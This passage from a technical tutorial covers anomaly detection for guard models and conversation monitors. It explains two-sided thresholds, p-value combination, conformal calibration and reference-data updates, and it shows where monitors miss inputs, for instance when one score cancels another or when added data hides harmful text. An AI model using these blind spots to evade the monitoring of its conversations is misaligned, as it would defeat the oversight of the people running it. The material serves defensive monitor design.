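If the dose test shows scores dropping well below normal, the simplest repair is to flag unusually low scores too, as the typicality test does. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the engineer allows 0.5% in each tail. If normal scores follow a bell curve, this raises the upper cut-off from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations above the mean and adds a lower cut-off 2.58 standard deviations below it.

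Adding a lower cut-off helps with some anomalies and hurts with others. In the invented dose test, recall at the 25% dose falls from 57% to 47% because the upper cut-off is now stricter. Recall also falls at the 50% dose, from 9% to 6%, and reaches only 14% at the 75% dose. At the 100% dose, where scores average 4 standard deviations below normal, it rises from almost nothing to 92%. Recall is poor at the middle doses because scores that go from high to low pass through the normal range, where no pair of cut-offs can catch them.

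The two tails don't have to be equal. For example, allowing 0.8% above and 0.2% below puts the cut-offs at 2.41 and −2.88, and recall is then 54% at the 25% dose and 87% at the 100% dose. An engineer who thinks low-scoring anomalies are rare may prefer this split.

A two-sided threshold makes sense for an anomaly score but not for a guard model's estimate of harm. The lowest harm scores belong to conversations that the model rates as clearly safe, so flagging them would mostly stop harmless chat. A two-sided threshold on perplexity can also flag harmless tool calls and form letters, which often have low perplexity. One remedy is to compare tool calls only with other tool calls, much as Haroush and colleagues compare an image with ordinary images of the class the network predicts.

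A detector can also apply two-sided limits to many measurements instead of to one final score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the smallest and largest value of every feature in each cluster. For a new image, it counts the features that fall outside each cluster's ranges, and the lowest count is the anomaly score. If a feature ranged from −0.2 to 0.5 in a cluster, a value of −0.3 or 0.7 adds one to that cluster's count.

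One group of features used by Yahiaoui and colleagues records how much of an image activates each of the network's filters. A blank image that activates almost nothing could therefore fall below many of the minimums, whereas its plain distance score might be ordinary. They report strong results on image benchmarks. The score saturates because it can't exceed the number of features, and an unusual combination of individually normal values doesn't raise it.

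### Combining detectors without cancelling alarms

Different detectors miss different inputs, so it makes sense to use several. Feng and colleagues combine their detectors' scores in a weighted sum. They need the weight partly because their Mahalanobis distances typically range from 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw outputs are far smaller.

When scores are summed, a very low score can cancel a high one. In the earlier example of a guard score and an unrelated weighted perplexity, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for safe conversations, the 1% threshold for the sum was 3.29. A harmful conversation in a repetitive format gets 3.5 from the guard model and −3 from perplexity. The sum is 0.5, which is typical of a safe conversation, even though only about one safe conversation in 4,300 has a guard score of 3.5 or more.

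The alternative is to convert each score into a p-value, the share of ordinary inputs that score at least as high, and raise an alarm if any p-value is small. With two detectors, a cut-off of 0.005 for each keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 1%. The guard model's p-value in this example is 0.0002, so the conversation triggers an alarm. A two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of two shares, the ordinary inputs that score at least as high and those that score at least as low. For the perplexity it would be 0.0027, so the low perplexity would trigger an alarm too.

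Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the same argument with two normally distributed scores that an anomaly shifts by +1 and −1. The shifts cancel when the scores are added, so the sum has the same distribution for anomalies as for ordinary inputs, and its recall equals its false positive rate. The table extends this example to larger shifts, using independent scores, one-sided p-values and a 1% false positive rate.

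| Shift in score A | Shift in score B | Recall of the sum | Recall if either p-value is below 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 69% | 48% |
| +4 | 0 | 69% | 92% |
| +4 | −4 | 1% | 92% |

The sum does better if both detectors respond moderately, and much worse if they disagree. An engineer could recover some of the loss in the top row by leaving each detector at its old 1% threshold, but false alarms would nearly double.

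Magesh and colleagues combined up to 11 scores from image classifiers at a 10% false positive rate. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the combination caught 97.0% to 98.0% of images from four strange datasets. The energy score alone caught 73.2% to 81.2%, and a Mahalanobis distance from one layer caught 82.8% to 91.0%. Some of the gain comes from using more layers. Combining only Mahalanobis distances, from five layers, raised recall on one dataset from 85.5% to 96.9%. But a 10% false positive rate is far too high for most monitors that score millions of conversations.

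Fisher's method, another way to combine p-values, adds −2 ln p over all the detectors. Because a p-value can't exceed 1, no term is negative, so a very low score from one detector can't cancel another's alarm. The harmful conversation above gets a total of 16.7, which exceeds the 1% threshold of 13.3 for two independent detectors. If the detectors aren't independent, the engineer has to find the threshold from ordinary data.

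The way p-values were combined mattered a good deal when Haroush and colleagues tested several methods inside image classifiers. The best arrangement used Simes, a method that responds to a few very small p-values, within each layer and Fisher's method across layers. It caught 96.4% of strange images on average and 83.7% in the worst case. Using Simes throughout caught 95.3% on average. Using Fisher's method within layers and Simes across them caught 90.1%, which fell to 80.1% when the detector summarised each filter's output by its mean instead of its maximum. Using just one layer caught at most 64.7%.

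Two scores can also be normal separately but strange together. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.95 on ordinary inputs, and a new input scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on one and 1.5 below on the other. Neither value is unusual, but the difference between them is more than nine standard deviations from its average. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) allows for this by computing p-values for pairs of layers as well as single layers. This step is optional for deep networks because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of layers.

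### Estimating p-values from ordinary data

Real scores rarely follow a bell curve, so engineers estimate p-values by ranking. They set aside n ordinary inputs, called a calibration set, and compute

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (1 + n)

A conformal p-value ranks a new conversation's score against the scores of safe conversations. If 4 of 999 safe conversations score at least as high as the new one, adding one to both counts gives a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005. This works for any detector, whatever the scale of its scores. But if extreme inputs score low, they get large p-values, so a detector with falling scores still needs a two-sided version that also gives small p-values to unusually low scores.

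The formula keeps the false positive rate at the target only on average over all possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration conversations and a 1% target, the monitor flags any input that scores higher than all 99. About one calibration set in seven will give an actual false positive rate above 2%. With 999 conversations, fewer than one in a hundred will.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops adjusted p-values that hold for the particular data an engineer has. Magesh and colleagues get a similar guarantee with stricter cut-offs and larger calibration sets. For 11 scores and a 1% target, one version of their rule requires a p-value of about 0.00015 if only one detector responds. A conformal p-value can be that small only with at least about 6,600 calibration inputs.

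These guarantees cover false alarms on inputs like those in the calibration set. They don't cover harmless conversations of a new kind, or recall. Magesh and colleagues note that recall can't be guaranteed without some knowledge of the anomalies.

### Changing the score or the default

Scaling the features to unit length changes the detector's scores, unlike the repairs so far. It may help if the score falls because the features shrink, as it did on average in the image tests of Müller and Hein. An engineer can check for this cause by recording the feature norm at each dose. If the norm stays steady while the score falls, scaling is unlikely to help.

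Another approach is to let the network drift toward its default output but make that output cautious. Kang and colleagues did this with a reward-predicting network that abstains by default. On ordinary images, it earned about as much reward as a standard classifier that always picked a label. Its lead over the classifier grew as the images got stranger.

The standard classifier was a weak baseline because it could not abstain, so Kang and colleagues added a stronger classifier that abstained when its confidence was too low. They adjusted this classifier's confidence using the strange images themselves. The reward-predicting network came fairly close to the stronger classifier's performance without seeing any strange images in training. They don't claim that their method is the best available.

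A guard model could allow a prompt, block it, or send it to a slower check. This example keeps the earlier penalties of 100 for a missed harm and 1 for a wrongly blocked prompt, and assumes a penalty of 0.2 for a slower check.

| Estimated probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of checking | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.2 | allow |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.2 | check |
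| 0.95 | 95 | 0.05 | 0.2 | block |

If 5% of the training prompts are harmful and the network learns to predict these costs, its best constant guess is the middle row. A prompt that the network can't interpret then goes to the slower check. This works only if the network's outputs drift to that default on strange prompts, and Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial images. The dose test can show whether they do. If so, the share of prompts sent to the slower check should rise with the dose and stay high.

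### Adding harmless anomalies to the reference data

Stricter monitoring produces more false alarms on inputs that are strange but harmless. Developers can review these inputs and add them to the data that defines "ordinary". When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations from their benchmark to the Mahalanobis detector's data, false alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%.

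The formula for the Mahalanobis distance suggests why so few examples are enough. Suppose the detector has 40,000 ordinary examples with a variance of 1 in some direction, and a group of harmless texts lies 200 standard deviations out in that direction. The group's squared distance is 40,000. Adding 20 of these texts raises the variance to about 1 + (20/40,000) × 200² = 21, which cuts the squared distance to about 1,900. In general, if the added texts make up a share f of the data, their squared distance in that direction can't exceed about 1/f, or 2,000 in this example. Feng and colleagues' experiments had typical distances of 50 to 100, which are 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so an extra 1,900 may no longer stand out.

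The same change also hides other inputs. The squared distance of a harmful text 10 standard deviations out in the same direction falls from 100 to about 5. The benchmark contains no harmful Swahili, so the unchanged recall doesn't rule this out. Before accepting such an addition, a developer should test the monitor on harmful conversations in the same language or format and repeat the dose tests.

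### No test covers every kind of strangeness

A detector that passes every dose test may still fail on a kind of strangeness that nobody tested. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no training method given only ordinary data can approach the best achievable error for every possible pair of ordinary and strange sources. One reason is that the two sources may overlap, so the same input could come from either. They extended the result from error rates to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

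Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible, whatever the detector, even if the sources of ordinary and strange inputs never overlap. Any finite set of ordinary examples leaves gaps, and the data can't show whether an input in a gap is a rare ordinary one or a strange one.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection becomes possible if we assume that every strange input is more than some known distance τ from all ordinary ones. The detector can then flag anything farther than τ from its nearest training example. It may need a lot of data, because the examples have to cover the ordinary region closely. Dividing each dimension into ten steps gives 100 cells to cover in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten dimensions.

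The assumption must also hold in the space where the detector measures distance. A blank image is far from any photograph in content, but if a network gives it features close to those of ordinary photographs, the guarantee doesn't apply. Scores can fall for this reason, and an engineer can't predict from theory whether a particular network will give strange inputs such features.

As a precaution, engineers can keep some kinds of strange input out of development. For example, they might use repetition and random tokens to choose the repairs, then test once on an unseen language and a new format. If the monitor passes only the tests used to tune it, the repair was probably too specific.

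Haroush and colleagues recommend keeping a set of specialised detectors and adding to it as new kinds of anomaly appear. Each addition requires stricter cut-offs to keep the overall false positive rate the same. If ten detectors share a 1% false positive rate equally, each gets 0.1%, and its cut-off rises from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations. An anomaly that raises only one detector's score, by 2.5 standard deviations, would then trigger it 28% of the time, compared with 57% if that detector were used alone.
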